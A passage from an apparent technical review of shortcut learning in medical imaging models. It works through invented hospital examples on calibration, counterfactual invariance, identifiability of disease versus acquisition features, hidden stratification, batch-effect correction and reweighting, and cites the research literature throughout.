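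Another cost concerns calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual rates. A network that uses only the lesion gives patients who have it a 75% probability of disease. That is right at A, but only 51% of such patients at B have the disease. As *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* explains, scores cannot have equal averages within each class and also be calibrated in every group if prevalence differs, apart from degenerate cases. The paper gives a standard formula for moving a calibrated probability $r$ from prevalence $\pi$ to prevalence $\pi^*$:

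$$r^* = \frac{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\, r}{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\, r + \frac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi}\,(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.75$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $\pi^* = 0.26$, the correction correctly gives 0.51. It works because the lesion is as common among diseased patients at one hospital as at the other, and the same is true among healthy patients. If severity also differs between the hospitals, correcting for prevalence is not enough.

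These objections apply most strongly to exact invariance. Petersen and colleagues accept that a moderate penalty, which only stops a network from encoding more information about the group than necessary, may be useful. They also think invariant features can help when a new site has no labelled images.

### Asking what a different machine would have changed

Hospitals are an indirect way to study the effect of a machine. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal in terms of the nuisance factor itself. Let $Z$ be the machine and $X(z)$ the image that would have resulted from machine $z$, with everything else unchanged. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, for every pair of machines $z$ and $z'$,

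$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

with probability 1. A predictor that uses only the lesion meets this definition if the lesion is equally visible on both machines. One that uses the portable trace does not, even if every hospital in the world uses portable machines in the same way, because the definition does not mention hospitals.

Nobody can check the definition directly in ordinary data, which contain one image of each patient at a time. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive consequences that data can reveal. If the label causes the image, a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy

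$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

If the label causes the image, an invariant model's scores must have the same distribution on both machines among diseased patients, and likewise among healthy patients. If the image causes the label, the requirement depends on why the machine and the label are associated. When a hidden common cause links them, the scores must have the same overall distribution on both machines. When the association comes from how researchers selected the cases, the scores must again match within each patient group, provided that the association is purely spurious.

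In diagnosis, this check resembles class-conditional invariance, but it compares machines instead of hospitals. The combined predictor that gave probabilities of 92%, 57%, 43% and 8% scores every diseased patient at least 57% on a portable film and at most 43% on a fixed film. It therefore fails the check in every row of the table of situations, and data from a single hospital are enough to show this. The check requires a record of which machine took each film, or a good proxy for it.

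Veitch and colleagues warn against treating the site as $Z$. In their example, $Z$ is a product review's score and the site is the website the review came from, and they see no reason why the website should not affect the review's quality. Similarly, sending a patient to another hospital could change the treatment and the course of the illness as well as the imaging machine, so the diagnosis would not necessarily stay the same.

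The check can also reject real signs of disease. It assumes that, within each class, the parts of the image the machine does not affect are independent of the machine. If staff use the portable machine for the most severe pneumonia, larger opacities will be more common on portable films even among patients with the same label. A network that measures opacities correctly would then fail the check. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards too much information when a common cause links the machine to genuine features.

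They tested the idea on text. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the alterations correlated with the review's score, then trained networks to predict the score with a penalty for differences between altered and unaltered reviews. They then switched the alterations in the test reviews and counted how many predictions changed. The share fell to 1.4% with the class-conditional penalty, which suited the causal structure, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. In another experiment, the label was the product's category and they swapped positive and negative adjectives. The marginal penalty made the network more sensitive to the swaps than no penalty did.

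### When the new hospital has a different prevalence

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, if the label causes the image, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest loss in training still has the lowest loss of any such predictor at a new site. This holds even if the relation between machine and disease changes, provided that the causal relationships and the prevalence stay the same.

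At hospital A, the best predictor based on the lesion gives probabilities of 75% and 25% and has a log loss of 0.562. Its log loss is the same at hospital B, but predictions of 51% and 10% from the same lesion would lower it to 0.471. The features are still the right ones, and only the probabilities need correcting for B's prevalence.

Overall error rates can change with prevalence too. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90% of diseased patients and 80% of healthy ones at every hospital. It misclassifies 15% of patients at A and 17.4% at B, where healthy patients are more common. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) derives the general result that, if scores in data pooled from several sources are independent of the source within each class, their overall distribution depends on the prevalence but not on how the cases are divided between sources.

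In *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, Jiang and Veitch (2022) examine how much of the guarantee holds when prevalence changes. They argue that counterfactual invariance should still improve performance at new sites because it removes features whose relation to the label varies, but they support this with an experiment rather than a proof. Their method does not need $Z$ to be recorded. It learns an invariant predictor and a separate correction for each site, and encourages the two to be independent within each class.

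They tested the method on four collections of everyday photographs with different proportions of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. When they trained on three collections and tested on the fourth, it beat ordinary training by 2.4 and 1.5 percentage points on two collections and was slightly worse on the other two. This is modest support, and everyday photographs are quite different from medical images. Their experiment with tissue images from several hospitals used equal class proportions, so it does not test the effect of prevalence.

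How much this limits the theory depends on how much prevalence varies in practice. Wang and Veitch suggest that small shifts are common, in which case an invariant predictor would remain nearly optimal. Zheng and Makar also hold prevalence constant in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, where retinal camera quality is a possible shortcut, and note that their analysis would otherwise need a reweighted loss. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) call constant prevalence potentially unrealistic in healthcare, since an older population will have more heart disease. The large differences in pneumothorax rates between public chest X-ray collections support this concern.

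Blaas and colleagues also show that the right advice can reverse depending on the source of the shift. A high body mass index can thicken the heart muscle, and it also affects the electrocardiogram that doctors use to detect the thickening. If patients at a new hospital are heavier, the disease is more common and the same recording corresponds to a different probability of disease. Giving the model the patient's body mass index keeps it accurate, because the probability of disease given both the recording and the index stays the same. Training the model to ignore the index does not keep it accurate.

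In one simulation, high readings indicated disease in one group of patients and low readings indicated it in the other. A model given only the reading did worse than chance when the second group grew from 40% of patients to more than 80%. A model also given the group remained optimal. But when the association between group and disease was spurious, including the group could make predictions less robust. Developers therefore need to know whether a variable causes the disease or is only correlated with it.

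Another approach allows the probability of disease to vary and estimates the varying part from unlabelled images. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, split the probability into a rule that is the same everywhere and a quantity specific to each site. In the simplest version, the lesion appears in 75% of diseased patients and 25% of healthy ones, and a new hospital finds it in 38% of its films. If $\pi$ is the prevalence there, then

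$$0.75\,\pi + 0.25\,(1-\pi) = 0.38$$

so $\pi$ is 26%, and the hospital can correct its predictions without a single label. Goddard and Xiang's method does this with the average of one feature given others, and it beat the methods they compared it with on simulated data and on measurements from a tunnel with adjustable lights.

The calculation requires a feature whose relation to the disease is constant. In the risk-group example, a developer who assumed that A's rates of portable use (80% and 20%) also held at B would find 10% portable films there and calculate a prevalence of −17%, an obvious error. But if both hospitals use the machine at those rates, B has 35.6% portable films and the calculation gives 26%, the same as when the lesion is used, so estimating prevalence cannot detect the stable shortcut.

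### Why passing an independence test is not enough

A network can pass the class-conditional check and still depend on the machine. For example, half of a hospital's diseased patients might have a lesion in the left lung and half in the right, with staff choosing between a portable and a fixed machine by coin toss. A network that flags only left-sided lesions on portable films and only right-sided lesions on fixed ones would flag half of the diseased patients on each machine and no healthy patients. Its output would be independent of the machine within each class, yet every diseased patient would have received the opposite result on the other machine.

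*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) analyses this gap. In its simplest case, $Z$ and the output are both binary, so each individual's output can be always 0, always 1, equal to $Z$ or opposite to $Z$. The data show the overall rates but not how common each of these patterns is. If the output is 1 half the time for either value of $Z$, the share of individuals whose output would stay the same if $Z$ changed could be anything from 0 to 100%.

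The rates can narrow this range. If a network detects 90% of diseased patients on each machine, it misses 10% on each, so at most 20% of diseased patients could receive a different result on the other machine. But Fawkes and Evans prove that independence conditions alone set no bound, even for yes-or-no outputs. If the causal assumptions hold, a predictor that fails the appropriate test is not counterfactually invariant.

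Veitch and colleagues present independence from $Z$ given $Y$ as a necessary condition for counterfactual invariance and state that it is not sufficient. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) describes this independence as what they call counterfactual invariance.

Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use variables $Z$ does not affect. A machine can affect every pixel, which would leave only functions that give every image the same score. There are exceptions. For example, if the portable machine made every pixel exactly 10 units brighter, the difference between two neighbouring pixels would be the same on both machines. A small change in noise would break this equality. But the result concerns only exact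 invariance, so it does not rule out a predictor whose scores barely change between machines, which might be good enough for a clinic.

Measuring how much the scores would change requires two versions of the same patient's image. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) creates the second version with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to change one attribute and keep everything else. This replaces the independence test with an assumption that the generator can separate the attribute from the rest of the image. If the generator has learned that portable films usually show pneumonia, it may add an opacity when it makes a film look portable, and a network that correctly responded to the opacity would appear to depend on the machine.

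## Whether a stable shortcut does harm

Removing a shortcut lowers accuracy wherever the shortcut works. At the three invented hospitals with the same practice, ignoring the machine lowered accuracy from 80% to 75%. If the shortcut never stopped working, removing it would mean 50 more wrong answers for every 1,000 patients.

### The case for keeping it

Signs that a chest film came from a portable machine can carry medical information. They may be a network's best evidence of a patient's frailty, which the film does not show directly. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) argues more generally that non-causal features can stand in for unrecorded causes, so leaving them out can make predictions worse, even in new environments.

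The relation does not have to stay exactly the same, either. Suppose a fourth hospital uses the portable machine for a share $q$ of its diseased patients and $1-q$ of its healthy ones. The combined predictor, trained where $q$ was 80%, still has a lower log loss than the lesion alone as long as $q$ is above about 66%. (Its accuracy falls behind sooner, once $q$ drops below 75%.)

The largest test of this argument used tabular data, not images. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted the features by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they classified education and former smoking as causes, high blood pressure as an effect, and obesity as "arguably causal", because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. They then trained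 about 42,000 models on different sets of features and tested them on the domains they were trained on and on new ones.

Models with all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, models restricted to causes did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone. Nastl and Hardt also tried IRM and the variance penalty on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and neither improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features.

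Nastl and Hardt's results are strong evidence against restricting a model to causes of the outcome, but a diagnostic model would also use the outcome's effects. A lung opacity is an effect of pneumonia, so their scheme would exclude it from the causal set along with the portable trace. They did not compare signs of disease alone with signs of disease plus shortcuts. In the five tasks with clear effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in new domains, which supports using lesions at least as much as using shortcuts.

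*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same distinction. A model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms, and one symptom looks different in populations with different skin tones. If skin tone doesn't affect the other symptom, a model that uses that symptom along with the causes is stable and can predict better than one that uses only the causes.

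Nastl and Hardt suggest one reason why using all the features worked. If the domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, they argue, the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the others. This is true if the change in how common a case is depends only on its features, but a new policy on portable machines can affect diseased and healthy patients with the same features differently. At the invented hospital that chose the machine by coin toss, healthy patients with portable films were 2.5 times as common as at the first three hospitals, and diseased ones only 0.625 times as common. For a patient with a portable film and no lesion, the probability of disease was 57% at the first three hospitals and 25% at that one, so the best prediction changed from diseased to healthy.

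### How large a change it takes

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to Nastl and Hardt by re-examining three of the tasks where using all the features had helped most. Many features labelled as causes, such as birthplace and race in predicting income, had a relation to the outcome that changed a lot between domains, while for many non-causal features that relation barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that some causes were mislabelled or that unmeasured confounders interfered, so the conditions under which theory favours causal features did not hold.

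They also ran a simulation, again without images. The outcome was

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ the non-causal ones and $s$ the strength of their relation to the outcome. They trained linear models with $s = 1$. The model with all the features won when $s$ was still 1 in the test, and the model with $x$ alone won when $s$ was −1.

If $b^\top r$ and the noise both have a variance of 1, and $r$ is independent of $x$, the expected squared error is $1 + (1-s)^2$ with all the features and $1 + s^2$ with $x$ alone. Using all the features is therefore better until the non-causal relation has lost half its strength, at $s = 1/2$. At $s = -1$, where the relation is reversed, the error is 5 with all the features and 2 with $x$ alone.

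The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory, and in their simulations causal features did best only after a strong shift. *CAFE* (2026), which also uses tabular data, reports that features built with causal guidance lost a quarter to a third as much performance under artificial shifts as features built from correlations. The researchers designed those shifts to leave causal mechanisms intact, which favours the causal method, but the method also kept 91 to 95% of its performance when the data changed from one American state to another or from 2014 to 2018.

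A few labelled cases from the new hospital can help in choosing between models. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that $n$ such cases are enough to identify the better of two candidate models if their errors differ by clearly more than about $1/n$ and the original training set is large enough. If the difference is smaller than that, no method can identify the better model reliably. Large shifts produce large differences, so they are the easiest to adapt to.

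### Relearning an unstable feature

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping features whose relationship to the label varies between sites, and relearning that relationship at each new site without labels from there. A predictor based on stable features gives each new case a provisional label. The method learns how the unstable features relate to these provisional labels, corrects for the labels' known error rates, and combines the evidence from the stable and unstable features.

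Suppose that a new hospital uses its portable machine mainly for routine checks, so only 20% of portable films come from diseased patients. Half of all its patients have the disease, and the lesion appears in the usual 75% of diseased and 25% of healthy patients. The lesion-based probabilities average 62.5% among diseased patients and 37.5% among healthy ones. On portable films they average 42.5%. If $p$ is the true share of portable films that show disease, then

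$$0.625\,p + 0.375\,(1-p) = 0.425$$

so $p$ is 20%, and the hospital has discovered the meaning of its own portable trace without a diagnosis. A lesion on a portable film now gives a probability of 43% instead of 75%.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that this method works, given enough unlabelled data, under three conditions. The stable features must relate to the label at the new site as they did at the training sites, they must be informative there, and they must be independent of the unstable features among patients with the same diagnosis. A stable shortcut can violate the first condition. If the portable trace related to the label in the same way at every training hospital, the method would treat it as stable and use it to produce the provisional labels, which would then be wrong at a hospital with a different policy.

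In their image experiments, the method reached 88% test accuracy on the coloured digits, compared with about 70% for IRM. On photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, it was best or joint best for three of the four styles. On Camelyon17, a set of pathology images from several hospitals, all the methods did about equally well once properly tuned, so the evidence that the method helps with medical images is weak.

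### When the practice changes

Testing a model at many hospitals gives little evidence of how it will perform next year, because staff can change their triage policy and manufacturers can change their software. For example, a software upgrade to a mammography machine can alter its images.

A stable shortcut may fail at every hospital at the same time, because the shared guidelines that make a practice uniform can also change it everywhere. The American advice to use portable machines for suspected COVID-19 could have had this effect. A pneumonia model trained before the pandemic that used portable machines as a shortcut might have overestimated the risk for many patients.

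### Patients who lack the shortcut

A shortcut can also do harm while the relation holds perfectly. Of every 1,000 patients at the three invented hospitals, 500 have the disease, and staff X-ray 100 of those on the standard machine. With a cut-off of 50%, the combined predictor misses all 100, even the 75 with a visible lesion. The lesion-only predictor misses 125 diseased patients, but only 25 of them were X-rayed on the standard machine. The combined predictor misses fewer people in total, but staff had not treated any of them as seriously ill.

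Chest drains are a real example of this problem, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung) covers distinct groups of patients that nobody has labelled separately, and a good overall score can hide a poor one in an important group. Their network detected pneumothorax much better when a drain was present. At a specificity of 50%, meaning it correctly cleared half the patients without a pneumothorax, it missed 1% of the cases with drains and 15% of those without. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without.

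Most of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, so the overall result mostly measured the model's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve such a model on that result alone. The test set would look fair because it reflected the hospital's patients.

The shortcut may not explain the whole gap. Small untreated collapses are subtle, and radiologists often miss them too. In a separate set of bone and joint X-rays, the same researchers found an AUC of 0.98 for implanted metal and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, although both counted as abnormal. They attribute this difference to faint signs and incomplete labels.

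This failure is not inevitable. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial network and found an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the most dangerous kind. Performance in every subgroup they examined was statistically non-inferior to overall performance. They counted an AUC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant.

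### Counting the same evidence twice

A shortcut can also mislead a clinician who already knows what it reveals. At the three invented hospitals, half the patients have the disease, so the odds of disease before any evidence are 1 to 1. A portable film multiplies the odds by 4, and a standard film divides them by 4. A lesion multiplies them by 3, and its absence divides them by 3.

Suppose a patient walks into the radiology department and has a lesion on a standard film. The combined model gives the correct odds of 3/4, a probability of 43%. But the clinician has seen the patient walk in and has already lowered the odds to 1/4. If she treats the model's 3/4 as fresh evidence and multiplies the two, she double-counts the patient's ability to stand and gets odds of 3/16, a probability of 16%.

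| Patient | Correct probability (and combined model's score) | Clinician with combined model | Clinician with lesion-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, portable film | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| Lesion, standard film | 43% | 16% | 43% |
| No lesion, portable film | 57% | 84% | 57% |
| No lesion, standard film | 8% | 2% | 8% |

The clinician reaches the right answer every time with the model that is less accurate by itself, because it gives her only information she does not already have. She could also be right by adopting the combined model's score, but then her own knowledge of the patient would add nothing.

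Radiologists seem to make this kind of mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. The radiologists treated the predictions as independent of their own information. They also gave the predictions too little weight, which reduces the double counting but may not eliminate it. If the clinician above gave the model's evidence half its proper weight (the square root of its odds), she would still estimate a probability of only 18% for the patient with a lesion on a standard film.

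The experiment does not show how much of the problem comes from shortcuts, because a radiologist and a model also share the evidence in the film itself. But a model that uses the circumstances of care adds to this overlap. The hip fracture network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite as an example of such confounding might do the same.

### Failures that averages hide

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line", and some researchers take it as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that inference in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to distinguish those with any abnormal finding from those with none, and tested the models on a fifth collection,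 MIMIC-CXR. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on new ones was 0.86.

They then searched the new films for a subset on which the correlation was as low as possible. On 55,000 of the 71,433 films, or 77%, it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on these films. The remaining films were enough to make the overall correlation strongly positive. In Camelyon17, subsets of about 27% and 41% of the images from two unseen hospitals also had negative correlations.

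A search like this could find a subset by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to choose the films and another to measure the correlation. The result held when the two groups had different network designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the films that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty did not explain the result. The chest X-ray subset had a higher proportion of patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs (68%, compared with 61% of all the new films).

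This shows that a developer who picks the model with the best average performance may pick one that is worse for a large group of patients. It does not identify the shortcut responsible, and the search can find the group only after many models have made predictions on labelled films from the new hospital. Salaudeen and colleagues also answer the objection that a correlation which holds on average in new data is not spurious. They argue that data collected from ordinary practice can carry the same bias into both training and testing, so the model seems to generalise while it fails patients who do not fit the pattern.

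### Predicting well here and detecting the disease

A high AUC at five hospitals is evidence that a model predicts pneumonia well at those hospitals under their current practice. Claiming that the model detects pneumonia also requires that its score respond to changes in the lung and stay the same when only the machine changes.

Some uses need only the first claim. A hospital might use the scores to forecast how many beds its pneumonia patients will need next week, or to estimate how many cases its archive contains. A shortcut does no harm in these uses as long as practice stays the same and staff check the totals from time to time.

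Detection matters when the model is used to find disease that nobody has yet suspected or treated, or to give a second opinion to a clinician who knows the patient. It also matters for monitoring treatment, since the output of a network that relies on chest drains might indicate recovery when a doctor removes the drain, even if the lung has not expanded.

Planning a change in care also requires a causally correct predictor. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) notes that spuriously correlated features can improve pure prediction but are no use for "what if" questions. If a hospital used the combined predictor to judge a plan to X-ray more ward patients standing up, the predicted number of pneumonia cases would fall even if every patient's lungs stayed the same.

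## What must be assumed to tell disease from acquisition

To build a model that detects a disease, developers have to know which image features the disease produces and which the equipment produces. If both kinds of feature have the same relation to the label at every hospital, developers cannot use images and labels alone to tell them apart, no matter how many they collect.

### Swapping the names

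Consider again the three invented hospitals with the same practice, but suppose that nobody knows what the two features in the films are, and call them F and G. Half of the patients have the disease. F appears in 75% of the diseased patients and 25% of the healthy ones, and G in 80% and 20%. Among patients with the same diagnosis, F and G are independent. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that F is a lung opacity and G is the trace of a portable machine. Of every 1,000 patients, 300 are diseased and have both features, 75 are diseased and have only F, and so on.
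2. Now swap the names, so that F is the trace and G is the opacity. Staff use the portable machine for 75% of the diseased and 25% of the healthy, and the opacity is visible in 80% and 20%. Every count stays the same.
3. A training procedure receives only the images, the labels and perhaps the names of the hospitals. These have the same distribution whichever feature is the opacity, so the procedure produces the same model.
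4. A model that relies only on F detects the disease if F is the opacity, and the machine if F is the trace. The reverse is true of a model that relies only on G, and a model that relies on both always uses the machine. No procedure can therefore be right under both sets of names.

More patients, or more hospitals with the same practice, would not show whether G is the opacity or the trace. But the answer determines how a new policy would affect a model that relies on G. If the hospitals started using the portable machine for everyone, the model's accuracy would stay at 80% if G were the opacity but fall to 50% if G were the trace.

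A radiologist could tell whether F comes from disease or acquisition by noticing that it lies inside the lung, but this requires knowledge of anatomy, which the labels do not contain. That knowledge would not help with an acquisition trace such as noise texture, which is also inside the lung and which nobody can see.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily identifiability can be lost when environments are pooled. It compares the coloured digits from the original test of IRM, where shape is the stable feature and colour the unstable one, with a mirror-image set. In the mirror-image set, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Pooling the environments gives the two sets identical proportions.

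IRM, which was given the environments, reached 66% accuracy on the original set and 85% on the mirror-image set when the unstable feature was reversed in the test data. A method that infers the environments from an ordinary model's behaviour reached 67% on the original set and 18% on the mirror-image set. Its built-in preference for shape was correct only for the original set.

With a stable shortcut, even knowing the environments is not enough. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove this for linear models with Gaussian features. If the shortcut depends on the label in the same way in every environment, the stable signal is unidentifiable at any sample size. (The theorem about having more environments than shortcut dimensions does not help, because it requires environments that differ.)

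If the shortcut's relation to the label varies, the amount of variation, $\gamma$, determines how much data a developer needs. Under further conditions, the required number of cases is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving the variation quadruples it. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 20% to 100%. They conclude that a few dissimilar environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

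### What can break the tie

A hospital where the machine has a different relation to the disease can distinguish F from G. As a simple check, Zhou and colleagues suggest calculating each feature's correlation with the label at every site and subtracting the lowest from the highest. At all three invented hospitals, the correlation is 0.5 for the lesion and 0.6 for the machine, so both differences are zero. Adding the hospital that chooses the machine by coin toss leaves the lesion's difference at zero and raises the machine's to 0.6.

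This check still assumes that the feature that varies is the shortcut. As with the invariance criteria, differences in severity or prevalence can make a real sign of disease vary too. At a prevalence of 26%, for example, the lesion's correlation with the label falls to 0.45.

Developers can also tell the two features apart with a record of which machine took each film, since it shows which feature goes with the machine. But they should not treat the machines as environments. Lin and colleagues prove that their method, which uses such extra information to divide the data, works only if that information does not help predict the label once the stable features are known. The machine does help predict it, so invariance training across machines would reject the lesion. Dividing the data by scan date might work better if hospitals had changed their policy on machines while the disease and its signs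 stayed the same.

The most direct solution is to control which machine scans each patient, for example by choosing it at random, so that only the opacity still predicts the disease. Scanning the same person on several machines also works, as with the "travelling subjects" that Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour (2025) describe in *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*.

### Comparing similar patients on different devices

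Without an intervention, researchers can use the record to compare similar patients scanned on different devices. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, set out what this requires for brain scans. A batch is a group of scans that share a source, such as a site or a study, and a batch effect is the change in a person's measurement that results from being in one batch instead of another. Let $X(b)$ be the measurement a person would have in batch $b$, $B$ the batch they were actually in, and $C$ their recorded traits, such as age and sex. Three conditions make the batch effect identifiable:

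- Consistency: the observed measurement is the one the person would have in their actual batch, so $X = X(B)$.
- Overlap, or positivity: people with any given combination of traits have some chance of being in every batch, so $P(B = b \mid C) > 0$.
- Ignorability: among people with the same recorded traits, the batch is unrelated to the measurements they would have, so $X(b) \perp B \mid C$. Nothing unrecorded may influence both.

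*How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience* (Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues, 2025), a review by some of the same researchers, explains that consistency requires each exposure to be single and well defined. If "portable" covered several machines with different software, there would be no single answer to how a patient's film would have looked on "the portable machine". The review adds a fourth condition, that one person's exposure does not affect another's outcome, which is rarely a concern with scans.

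Overlap can fail for medical reasons. A patient too ill to stand cannot have a standing film at any hospital, so data from ordinary practice will never contain a standing film of such a patient.

Ignorability is the hardest condition to meet, because staff often choose the machine for reasons missing from the data. Suppose that half of the patients with pneumonia have a severe case. An opacity is visible in 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, whichever machine takes the film. Staff use the portable machine for 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones. Among all patients with pneumonia, opacities then appear on 78% of portable films and 64% of standard films. Comparing patients of the same severity would show no difference between the machines, but a researcher without a record of severity could not make that comparison and would attribute the 14-point gap to the machine.

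### When the data give no answer

Researchers often try to remove batch effects with ComBat, a program that estimates a shift and a change of scale for each batch and reverses them. A common version also adjusts for traits such as age, usually by assuming a straight-line relation. If the batches cover different age ranges, that relation is assumed to hold even at ages missing from one of the batches.

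Suppose a brain measurement stays at 100 until age 50 and then falls by 1 a year. Site A scans people aged 30 to 50, and site B scans people aged 60 to 80 on an identical scanner. The average is 100 at site A and 80 at site B. A regression with one slope for age and one offset for site estimates a fall of 0.5 a year, midway between the slopes at the two sites. Over the 30 years between the average ages, that explains 15 of the 20 points. The regression wrongly attributes the other 5 to the scanner.

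Bridgeford and colleagues instead restrict the comparison to people who have counterparts in the other batches:

1. Predict each person's batch from their traits, and drop people whose predicted probability for any batch is unusually high or low.
2. Choose a reference dataset and match its members to similar people in the others. The match must be exact for traits such as sex and very close for age.
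3. Estimate the batch effect from the matched people with ComBat.
4. If fewer than 30 people remain, stop and report that the data cannot answer the question.

To test only whether a batch effect exists, they follow the first step with a statistical test instead of matching and ComBat. The limit of 30 is a convention, and they advise against treating it as a strict rule.

In simulations where the outcome was linearly related to the trait, all the methods removed the batch effect. When the relation was nonlinear, the ordinary versions of ComBat estimated the batch effect incorrectly unless the batches overlapped almost completely. Matching did nearly as well as a method that was given the true relation.

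Bridgeford and colleagues then examined 27 neuroimaging datasets with more than 1,700 people. Each scan produced a connectome, a map of the connections between brain regions. The only traits that every dataset recorded were age, sex and continent. Of the 351 pairs of datasets, 242 (69%) had too few comparable people for an answer. In one such pair, one dataset contained only women and the other only men, and their ages did not overlap.

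Among the pairs that allowed an answer, 66% showed a significant batch effect. A conventional test that accounted for the same traits but did not require overlap found effects in 27% of pairs, and almost never where overlap was low. A researcher could easily take the failure to find an effect in those low-overlap pairs as evidence that the scanners agreed, when the data contained almost no information either way.

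The choice of method also affected later findings. In five North American datasets with similar participants, the researchers looked for the 100 connections that differed most between men and women. The three conventional corrections gave similar lists, which were closer to the list from uncorrected data than to the one from matching. Nobody knows the true list, so this does not prove that matching was right. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey of MRI methods that current techniques can remove differences between sites, but researchers still need to verify that the biological information survives.

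Age, sex and continent are unlikely to be enough for ignorability, as Bridgeford and colleagues acknowledge. Recording more traits would make ignorability more plausible, but it would also make similar people harder to find, so the share of pairs without an answer could only grow. The review by Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues examined a study of 11,757 American children at 21 sites. Every trait they compared except the proportion of boys differed between sites, including parental income and education. If income affects brain development, a correction that omits it will count some of its effect as a scanner effect.

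According to the review, no method can verify ignorability from the data. Researchers can detect poor overlap because some people have no match, but they can't detect an unrecorded trait this way. They have to argue for ignorability from what they know about how people came to be scanned where they were, and they can estimate how much an unrecorded trait might change the result.

### Reweighting the films

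Overlap matters just as much when the aim is to train a diagnostic model. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give each training case a weight that makes the label $Y$ and a recorded nuisance factor $V$ independent:

$$u(y, v) = \frac{P(Y = y)\,P(V = v)}{P(Y = y,\, V = v)}$$

At the three invented hospitals, half of the patients have the disease and half of all films are portable. If the two were independent, each of the four combinations would make up 25% of the films. In fact, diseased patients with portable films make up 40%, so their weight is 0.25/0.40, or 0.625. Diseased patients with standard films make up 10%, so their weight is 0.25/0.10, or 2.5. For healthy patients the weights are the other way round. Applied to 1,000 patients, they give:

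| Lesion | Machine | Diseased, weighted | Healthy, weighted | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Portable | 300 × 0.625 = 187.5 | 25 × 2.5 = 62.5 | 75% |
| Yes | Standard | 75 × 2.5 = 187.5 | 100 × 0.625 = 62.5 | 75% |
| No | Portable | 100 × 0.625 = 62.5 | 75 × 2.5 = 187.5 | 25% |
| No | Standard | 25 × 2.5 = 62.5 | 300 × 0.625 = 187.5 | 25% |

Knowing the machine no longer changes the probability of disease, so ordinary training on the weighted films would produce the predictor that uses only the lesion. In effect, the weights make the films from all three hospitals look like films from the one that chose the machine by coin toss. The same weighting would have worked with films from a single hospital.

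If staff had X-rayed every diseased patient on the portable machine, the share of diseased patients with standard films would be zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the weight would be undefined. A model could classify every standard film as healthy, and the data would contain no counterexample. The breast MRI experiment with field strength and the COVID-19 collections with separate sources for cases and controls both had this problem.

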